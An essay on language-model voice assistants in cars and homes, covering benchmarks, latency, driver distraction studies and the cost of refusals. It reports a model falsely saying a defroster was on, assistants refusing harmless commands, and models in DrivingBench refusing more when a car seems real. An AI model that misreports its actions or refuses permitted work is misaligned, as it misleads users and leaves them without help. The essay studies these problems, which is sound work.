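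Another example from Wu and colleagues shows that a response can score well without being very helpful. A driver with fogged windows asks for the front defroster. The rules require the fan to run at level 2 or higher, but the researchers have removed the fan control. The unassisted model switched on the defroster and the air conditioning and reported that the defroster was on, but left the fan at zero. TRACE replied that it couldn't raise the fan and therefore couldn't turn on the defroster. The benchmark counts this as correct, and it was certainly more honest, but the driver still can't see well. If the car has a fan dial, a better reply would add, "Please turn up the fan with the dial." Afroze and colleagues include this kind of handover to manual control among the responses they test.

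### Devices that do not exist

Commands for missing devices were not easy for the language models of early 2025 to handle, even though whether a home contains a device is a plain fact. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 170,000 commands for *HomeBench*, covering 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Some commands named a device or function that the home lacked, and the model had to return an error instead of acting.

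GPT-4o caught 79.1% of these invalid commands when they were given one at a time. When a request contained several commands, all invalid, it got the whole request right in none of the 97 cases. That score overstates the failure, because one mistake fails the whole request. With partial credit, GPT-4o scored 55.2% on the same requests. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its success on whole requests from zero to 61.9%.

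Requests that mix valid and invalid commands proved harder. If someone says "turn on the bedroom lamp and the balcony heater" in a home with no balcony heater, the assistant should turn on the lamp and say that it can't find the heater. Even with examples, GPT-4o handled only 23.4% of such requests correctly, and OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 13 models, handled 38.5%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current performance.

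Two other findings from HomeBench are less dated. Li and colleagues shortened the prompt by including only the rooms that a search program picked as relevant, but the program often picked the wrong ones. The model then did worse on valid commands and better on invalid ones, because it could not distinguish a device missing from the prompt from one missing from the home. As with the general safety advice, a test containing only commands that the assistant should reject would have counted this as an improvement.

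Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, on HomeBench's commands. It then outperformed GPT-4o, which had been given examples, on every type of request, and its performance held on two kinds of device that were not in its training data. But its success rate stayed below 70% on valid requests for several devices and on mixed requests. For a manufacturer with a fixed list of functions, training a small model on that list may be a better choice than paying to use a large one.

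Many errors in these tests are mistakes of format rather than judgement. About a third of GPT-4o's errors in HomeBench involved the format, such as quotation marks where there should have been none. In the vehicle scenarios, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the required format in 8.9% of its answers, although Afroze and colleagues' program could still read the decision every time. If the program in a real machine can't read the model's answer, it should take no action and tell the user.

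### How long the answers take

Models that reason before they answer tend to choose better, but they take longer. In CAR-bench, GPT-5 took an average of 22.7 seconds per step and completed 66% of ordinary tasks on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 took 5.3 seconds and completed 63%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, took 1.1 seconds and completed 48%. One request can take several steps, so the driver may wait several times as long.

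Some commands also take much longer than average. When Feakins and colleagues spoke their 30 commands aloud, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took an average of 17.5 seconds to choose a script, and one command took 105 seconds from start to finish. A car at 120 km/h covers 3.5 kilometres in that time. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but found it too slow to test.

Checking the model's work can add to the wait. AgentGuardUtil took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 seconds for the baseline. TRACE lengthened the typical task from 21.2 to 25.9 seconds and raised the cost per attempt from 17 to 27 cents.

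Matveev's entry was faster and more reliable than its baseline. A typical hidden task took 3.1 seconds, down from 5.0, on servers with unusually fast chips. The model writes one short program that can look up the windows, check the result and close two of them. An ordinary assistant would call the model again after each lookup. Because the rules are in code, the model also doesn't have to work out the same policy every time. With GPT-5.5, the same design took 14.1 seconds. All these times depend on the servers and how busy they are, and none include delays from a weak mobile signal.

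### Typed words and patient drivers

CAR-bench, HomeBench and the 202 vehicle scenarios all give the model clean text, as does *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), although it tests a real carmaker's prototype. Speech makes the job harder. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested assistants on 278 tasks that require following a company's rules. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in writing. Voice assistants completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. The voice assistants use different models from the written one, so sound alone doesn't explain the whole gap. The drop from clear to noisy audio better indicates how a car's cabin might affect performance. *DuplexWorld* (2026) has since added navigation to tests of this kind, but finding a route by voice doesn't show that an assistant can be trusted to control the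 headlights.

Simulated drivers are also easier to deal with than real ones. In CAR-bench, the simulated driver is instructed not to object when the assistant changes something nobody asked for, so the benchmark can't measure how often a person would notice the mistake and undo it. The case for acting at once depends on how often people would do that. Kirmayr and colleagues found no significant difference between simulated drivers of different ages, manners and technical knowledge, but this is weak evidence about real people because the same language model wrote the words for all of the simulated drivers.

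Simulated drivers also make mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's failures over five attempts at each task. In four of the 50 ambiguous tasks, the simulated driver's errors were the only reason GPT-5 did not succeed on all five attempts. Scores on this benchmark are therefore slightly too low, and even a flawless assistant would probably score below 100%.

The size of a test set matters most for rare and dangerous errors. The competition's hidden set had only ten ambiguous tasks, so an assistant that got all ten right could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail a quarter of such requests. The tests also give every task the same weight, so a mistake with the fan speed counts as much as one with the headlights. A manufacturer would learn more by testing several hundred variations of the few commands that can hurt someone, with the machine in different states, than by testing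 a broad sample of everything the assistant can do.

The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were current in the summer of 2026. Their successors may handle ambiguity better, but they may also refuse in new situations. *DrivingBench* (2026) connected language models to the steering, accelerator and brakes of a 2022 Toyota Corolla. During development, some models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, often refused to drive the real car. Refusing to steer a car on a road may be sound judgement, and it doesn't show that the same model would refuse to lower a window. But if a model behaves more cautiously when the car appears to be real, a carmaker that tests only in simulation might not discover the refusals before selling the cars.

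## What questions, delays and refusals cost the user

A language model that asks or refuses more often will wrongly execute fewer commands, but it leaves the user with more to do. The earlier comparison of acting, asking and refusing used invented penalties of 0.5 for a question and 1 for a refusal. Researchers have measured parts of the real burden on users, and they know most about drivers' attention, less about waiting, and very little about what people do after a refusal.

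### Talking while driving

The largest of these studies predates language models. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (2016), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues had 257 people aged 21 to 70 drive ten 2015 car models around residential streets in Salt Lake City. They used each car's voice system to call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio. A red light flashed at the edge of their vision every three to five seconds, and they pressed a switch when they saw it. Slow responses and missed flashes suggest a driver has little attention to spare.

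The researchers combined these responses with the drivers' own ratings into a score from 1 (only driving) to 5 (driving while checking sums and memorising words). The voice systems averaged 3.34 and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Those that took longer or confused people tended to score worse. After five days of practice, drivers still responded about 42% more slowly when using the voice system than when only driving. The slowing faded steadily after the task ended but was still measurable up to 27 seconds later.

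Those systems needed more exact phrasing than current ones, so the scores may not apply to a new car. Strayer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is more useful here because its speech recognition was perfect. Listening to messages scored about 2, the same as a phone call, while composing replies scored 3. Spoken feedback such as "Turning off the reading lights" only requires listening, while a question also requires a reply. This supports acting without asking when a mistake would be harmless, though the real difference is probably smaller because saying "cabin lights" is much easier than dictating a message.

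Newer assistants still take up drivers' attention. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Live on public roads in Maryland. The five researchers, two of whom work for Google, recruited 32 drivers and excluded six for reasons such as equipment failure. This time the signal was a vibration on the collarbone, and the drivers followed a map on the car's screen throughout.

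| What the driver did | Signals missed | Time looking at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only followed the map | 28.7% | 16.5 s in 5 minutes | 10.8 s |
| Made a hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 13.2 s in about 1.5 minutes | 9.8 s |
| Asked Gemini one question | 44.5% | 5.6 s in 35 seconds | 3.9 s |
| Had a longer conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 10.1 s in about 2 minutes | 7.4 s |
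| Checked sums and memorised words | 52.3% | 13.3 s in 6 minutes | 19.1 s |

Talking to Gemini distracted drivers about as much as a phone call. They missed roughly 15 more signals in every 100 than when they only followed the map. The miss rate did not rise as conversations went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes. A second question therefore probably doesn't make a driver less attentive than the first did, but it prolongs the distraction.

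Drivers spent 16% of a single exchange looking at the screen, about twice the share for a longer conversation, probably because they had to tap the screen twice to start each interaction. If so, an assistant that refuses a command and then closes the conversation could make drivers look at the screen more than one that keeps listening for a corrected request.

Missed signals don't necessarily lead to crashes. Monk and colleagues cite studies of everyday driving that found no higher crash risk during hands-free conversations, perhaps because drivers slow down or stop talking when the road gets difficult. Strayer and colleagues treat the extra load as a reason for caution. Both groups agree that talking slows drivers' responses, but they disagree about how much that matters for safety. However, a driver on the phone can often choose when to speak, whereas an assistant may ask a question in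 the middle of a junction. The assistant could reduce this problem by delaying non-urgent questions until the car has left the junction.

### Steadier driving with ChatGPT

One simulator study seems to contradict this. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 drivers (average age 24) each complete three drives of about 15 minutes: one with no assistant, one with an assistant that only played scripted remarks, and one with a GPT-4-based assistant they could talk to freely. Each drive included four stressful events, such as a child running into the road or another car cutting in.

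The drivers' lane position varied about 16% less with the ChatGPT-based assistant than in either of the other drives. Their acceleration and braking were also steadier, but steering effort did not differ significantly.

These results are compatible with the findings on attention because the studies tested different things. Bond and colleagues set no tasks, so drivers could wait for a quiet stretch of road before speaking, and a few never spoke to the assistant. The other two studies told drivers what to do and roughly when. The measures also differ, and a driver can hold a steady line along a familiar kind of road but still be slow to notice a signal. Of the 251 driver remarks that Bond and colleagues sorted by topic, only ten asked for an action, and six of those were for music, so their study provides little evidence about commands that control the car.

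Conversation may help a driver who is tired rather than busy. *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025), from ETSC, a European road safety organisation, describes a simulator experiment on late-night driving. Repeating phrases and answering an assistant's questions kept drivers more alert than listening or doing nothing. A question about the cabin lights might therefore help a sleepy driver stay alert on an empty motorway, though it would be a poor substitute for stopping to rest.

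### When the assistant keeps getting it wrong

An assistant's mistakes also use up attention. In *The Effect of Speech Interface Accuracy on Driving Performance* (Kun, Paek and Medenica, 2007), 20 people followed a car along a winding simulated road while giving commands to a police radio. The researchers set the system in advance to get either 89% or 44% of commands right, whatever the driver said. At 44%, drivers had to work harder at steering, and they wandered more in their lane if they also had to press a button on the centre console before each command. At 89%, the button made no difference.

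So a physical step that is little trouble for most drivers could be a hazard for someone the system often mishears. A button on the steering wheel might avoid this, but the researchers did not test one. They called 44% unrealistically low, and even at that level, a few failed attempts in a row are unlikely to cause a crash by themselves.

The same experiment compared two kinds of failure. Half the drivers heard the system select the wrong channel and had to cancel before trying again, while the other half heard it say that it had not understood. The type of failure had no significant effect on their driving. This weakly suggests that for harmless commands, a wrong action is no more distracting than a failure to act, but with only ten drivers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

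Mistakes were common outside the laboratory too. For *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Performance Evaluation*, a report to the US road safety regulator, Jenness, Boyle and colleagues (2016) watched 64 people use voice control in their own cars. The drivers often had trouble even with tasks they had chosen and knew well, but they didn't necessarily blame the system. A manufacturer that judges its assistant by counting complaints will therefore underestimate how often it fails.

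### Waiting for a result

In laboratory experiments by Jenness and colleagues, longer delays made people look away from the road more but also notice a vibration faster. One explanation is that people rest mentally during a pause but look at the screen to see whether anything is happening. A designer who measured only one of these effects would misjudge whether to speed the system up.

Some requests now take so long that the assistant needs to say something while the user waits. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study led by BMW researchers, tested two ways of handling tasks that lasted 26 or 45 seconds. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, plan a route and add a charging stop. Both versions of the assistant finished at the same time, but one stayed silent until its final answer, while the other spoke and displayed an update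 every five seconds, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts".

The 45 participants, all recruited through a car company, rated the version with updates about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale. They trusted it 0.3 points more, also on a seven-point scale. They found the task less demanding by about 4 points out of 100, mainly because they felt less frustrated. The researchers had expected the extra speech to make the task more demanding.

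The study doesn't show that updates make driving safer. Participants "drove" by clicking a mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane, and the reported results are all their own ratings. The updates were also always correct, so the study couldn't measure whether they help drivers catch the assistant's mistakes. In a real car, a driver who hears the wrong contact's name after ten seconds might be able to stop the assistant before it sets a route to the wrong house.

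In interviews afterwards, participants wanted the assistant to ask when a request was ambiguous, even once they trusted it. They wanted more checking before it contacted people or sent emails, and less for minor choices. One said, "McDonald's, just take the faster one." Many wanted the updates to get shorter as the assistant proved reliable, and several asked for a way to mute it. These preferences fit the view that the response should depend on the harm a mistake could do, although they come from people who had just used an assistant that never failed.

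### What people do after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can rephrase the command, use another control, pick up a phone, give up, or stop using the assistant. None of the driving studies above measured how often each happens, but some of the incidents described earlier show what can follow.

Some people rephrase their commands, like the Chinese owners who asked for "all lights" to go off. If no wording will work, the assistant should say so, or the driver will waste time trying other phrases.

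Some users work around a refusal. After the Android Auto refusals, one user found that the Gemini app still accepted the same commands. If a driver opens the app on the road, they are handling a phone instead of making a spoken request. Monk and colleagues cite evidence that looking at and handling devices raises crash risk, while hands-free talking does not. Refusing a harmless command for safety can therefore make the journey more dangerous.

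A refusal is more useful when the assistant offers an alternative. If it says, "I can't turn on your heating while you're driving, but I can remind you when you park," the driver has less reason to reach for the phone.

People may also forgive more failures than designers fear. The ChatGPT-based assistant in the simulator mishandled about 35% of requests, yet 25 of 39 drivers liked it best of the three conditions. However, they had used it for only one short drive, it was new to them, and nothing depended on its answers. Drivers whose requests are refused every day for a month may feel differently.

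### Whose risk is it?

Some people object to refusals even when they cause no delay. An adult may eat raw eggs or leave a stew in the oven overnight without asking anyone's permission. On this view, an assistant that refuses to hold an oven at 90°C for ten hours is overriding a decision that belongs to the owner. The owner may also know something the oven's sensors can't detect, such as that a friend is staying up to watch it. And if the manufacturer blocks the command mainly to avoid being sued, it is putting its own interests ahead of the customer's.

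An owner who accepts a risk is seldom the only person exposed to it. A kitchen fire in a block of flats can spread to the neighbours, and driving without headlights endangers a child in the back seat and a cyclist ahead, neither of whom agreed to it. The owner may not have chosen the risk either, since the recogniser may have misheard or a guest may have spoken. If the device refuses a spoken command, the owner can still carry out the action by hand, for example by turning a knob.

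Defenders of choice can answer that almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so this reasoning could justify refusing nearly any command. Comparing the voice command with the manual control can settle many of these disputes. If anyone can set an oven to 250°C by hand, regulators and the manufacturer have already accepted the risk that a hot oven poses to the neighbours. Refusing the same setting by voice needs a reason specific to speech, such as the chance that nobody is in the kitchen. That reason no longer applies when the cook is standing at the oven and has confirmed the temperature, so the assistant should obey.

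An owner could also allow a risky action in advance. Switching on "allow overnight cooking by voice" at the oven's panel is better evidence of a deliberate decision than a single spoken command at midnight. But the setting would affect everyone in the home, so it should apply only to the owner's commands and expire after a few weeks. Cars should not offer such a setting for headlights, because much of the risk would fall on other road users, who cannot agree to it.

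### People who cannot use the knob

Telling users to turn a knob doesn't help someone who can't reach, turn or see it. Most owners can set the Remote Start dial on the LG oven in a few seconds, but someone who can't turn it can't use the function. A blind customer has a similar problem at a kiosk that shows the order only on a screen, and needs to hear the items and the total before paying.

The dial is meant to show that a person is at the oven and wants it to heat, but other devices can show this too. A helper could pair a large wireless button with the oven once, by holding down a control on the oven while the owner presses the button. From then on, the oven would obey a spoken command to heat only if the owner also pressed the button within a minute. Radio signals pass through walls, so the press would show that the owner agreed but not that they were in the kitchen. A very short-range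 link, or a button fixed to the worktop, would show both.

A trusted device is a phone, watch or key that the owner has registered with the machine, which accepts certain commands only while the device is nearby. The owner doesn't have to press anything, so it suits people who can't operate a switch. But if the owner is in the kitchen with the television on, the device is nearby and a line in a film could still start the oven. Having the machine read the command back aloud and require a specific phrase in reply would reduce that risk.

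Neither device helps once something is burning. "Stop" should always work by voice alone. A person who can't reach the dial may not be able to take the food out either, so the oven should also switch itself off after a set time and alert a helper.

### People whom the recogniser mishears

People with some accents, older people and people with speech impairments may face more recognition errors, and published averages can hide this. In an invented example, a recogniser fails on 5% of sentences from nine users in ten and on 20% from the tenth, so its overall error rate is only 6.5%. If the assistant asks a clarifying question and then asks for confirmation, it must recognise the command and both replies correctly. That works first time for 86% of commands from the nine users but only 51% from the tenth.

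Users whom the assistant is more likely to mishear need more clarifying questions than others do, but it may mishear their answers too. It should therefore let them answer without speaking, for example by pressing one of two buttons on the steering wheel, for "cabin lights" and "headlights". It should also wait longer for someone who stammers, and never cut off an answer after a fixed two seconds.

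The size of the gap is hard to judge from current tests. *τ-Voice* added background noise and varied accents together, so its results don't separate the effect of accent from that of noise. The driving studies mostly left out the people likely to have the most trouble. Strayer and colleagues recruited only people who "spoke well-articulated English". Bond and colleagues required fluent English, normal or corrected sight and hearing, and the ability to drive with both hands and feet. Monk and colleagues excluded people over 60 and anyone who used a voice assistant less than three times a week. People whom assistants rarely understand are unlikely to use one that often. The averages in these studies therefore come largely from people for whom voice control works well.

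Voice systems distract older drivers more, even when recognition makes no difference. In the 2015 cars, the gap in response time between the youngest and oldest drivers was 18% when they were only driving and 30% when they used the voice system. The gap in missed flashes also widened. An extra question thus demands more attention from a 65-year-old driver than from a 25-year-old. Strayer and colleagues point out that people aged 55 to 64 are the most likely to buy a new car.

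### An experiment that could settle the price

An experiment would need to assign drivers at random to one of four assistants and include the same misheard and unsafe commands in every group's test. The first assistant would act and announce what it was doing, the second would ask a clarifying question, the third would ask for confirmation, and the fourth would refuse and name the manual control. In a simulator, the assistant could turn off the headlights without hurting anyone.

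Comparing asking with acting at once requires timing corrections as well as questions. If answering a question takes four seconds and undoing a harmless mistake takes 12, one correction takes as long as three questions, so acting at once saves time when fewer than a third of the assistant's guesses are wrong. If a correction takes 40 seconds because the assistant mishears that too, asking is quicker when more than one guess in ten is wrong.

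Jenness and colleagues concluded that no single measure can capture the distraction from a voice system, so the researchers should record glances, missed signals and lane position as well as time. They should keep recording for at least 30 seconds after each exchange, because drivers in the 2015 cars were slowed for nearly that long. They should also count how many of the system's wrong actions each driver noticed, because a design can seem effortless if drivers overlook its mistakes.

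To study the effects of refusals, researchers would need cameras and logs to record what each driver did in the few minutes after a refusal, especially whether they picked up a phone. Finding out whether people abandon the assistant takes months and many more participants. If 10% of drivers gave up on one design and 20% on another, researchers would need about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Gemini, ChatGPT and BMW studies had at most 45 participants each.

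The experiment should include enough older drivers, people with strong accents, and people with speech or movement impairments to report each group's results separately. Some of these participants should use a paired button or a trusted device instead of the standard physical step. If 95% of drivers barely notice that step but the other 5% can no longer use the function, an average would suggest that the step causes almost no inconvenience.
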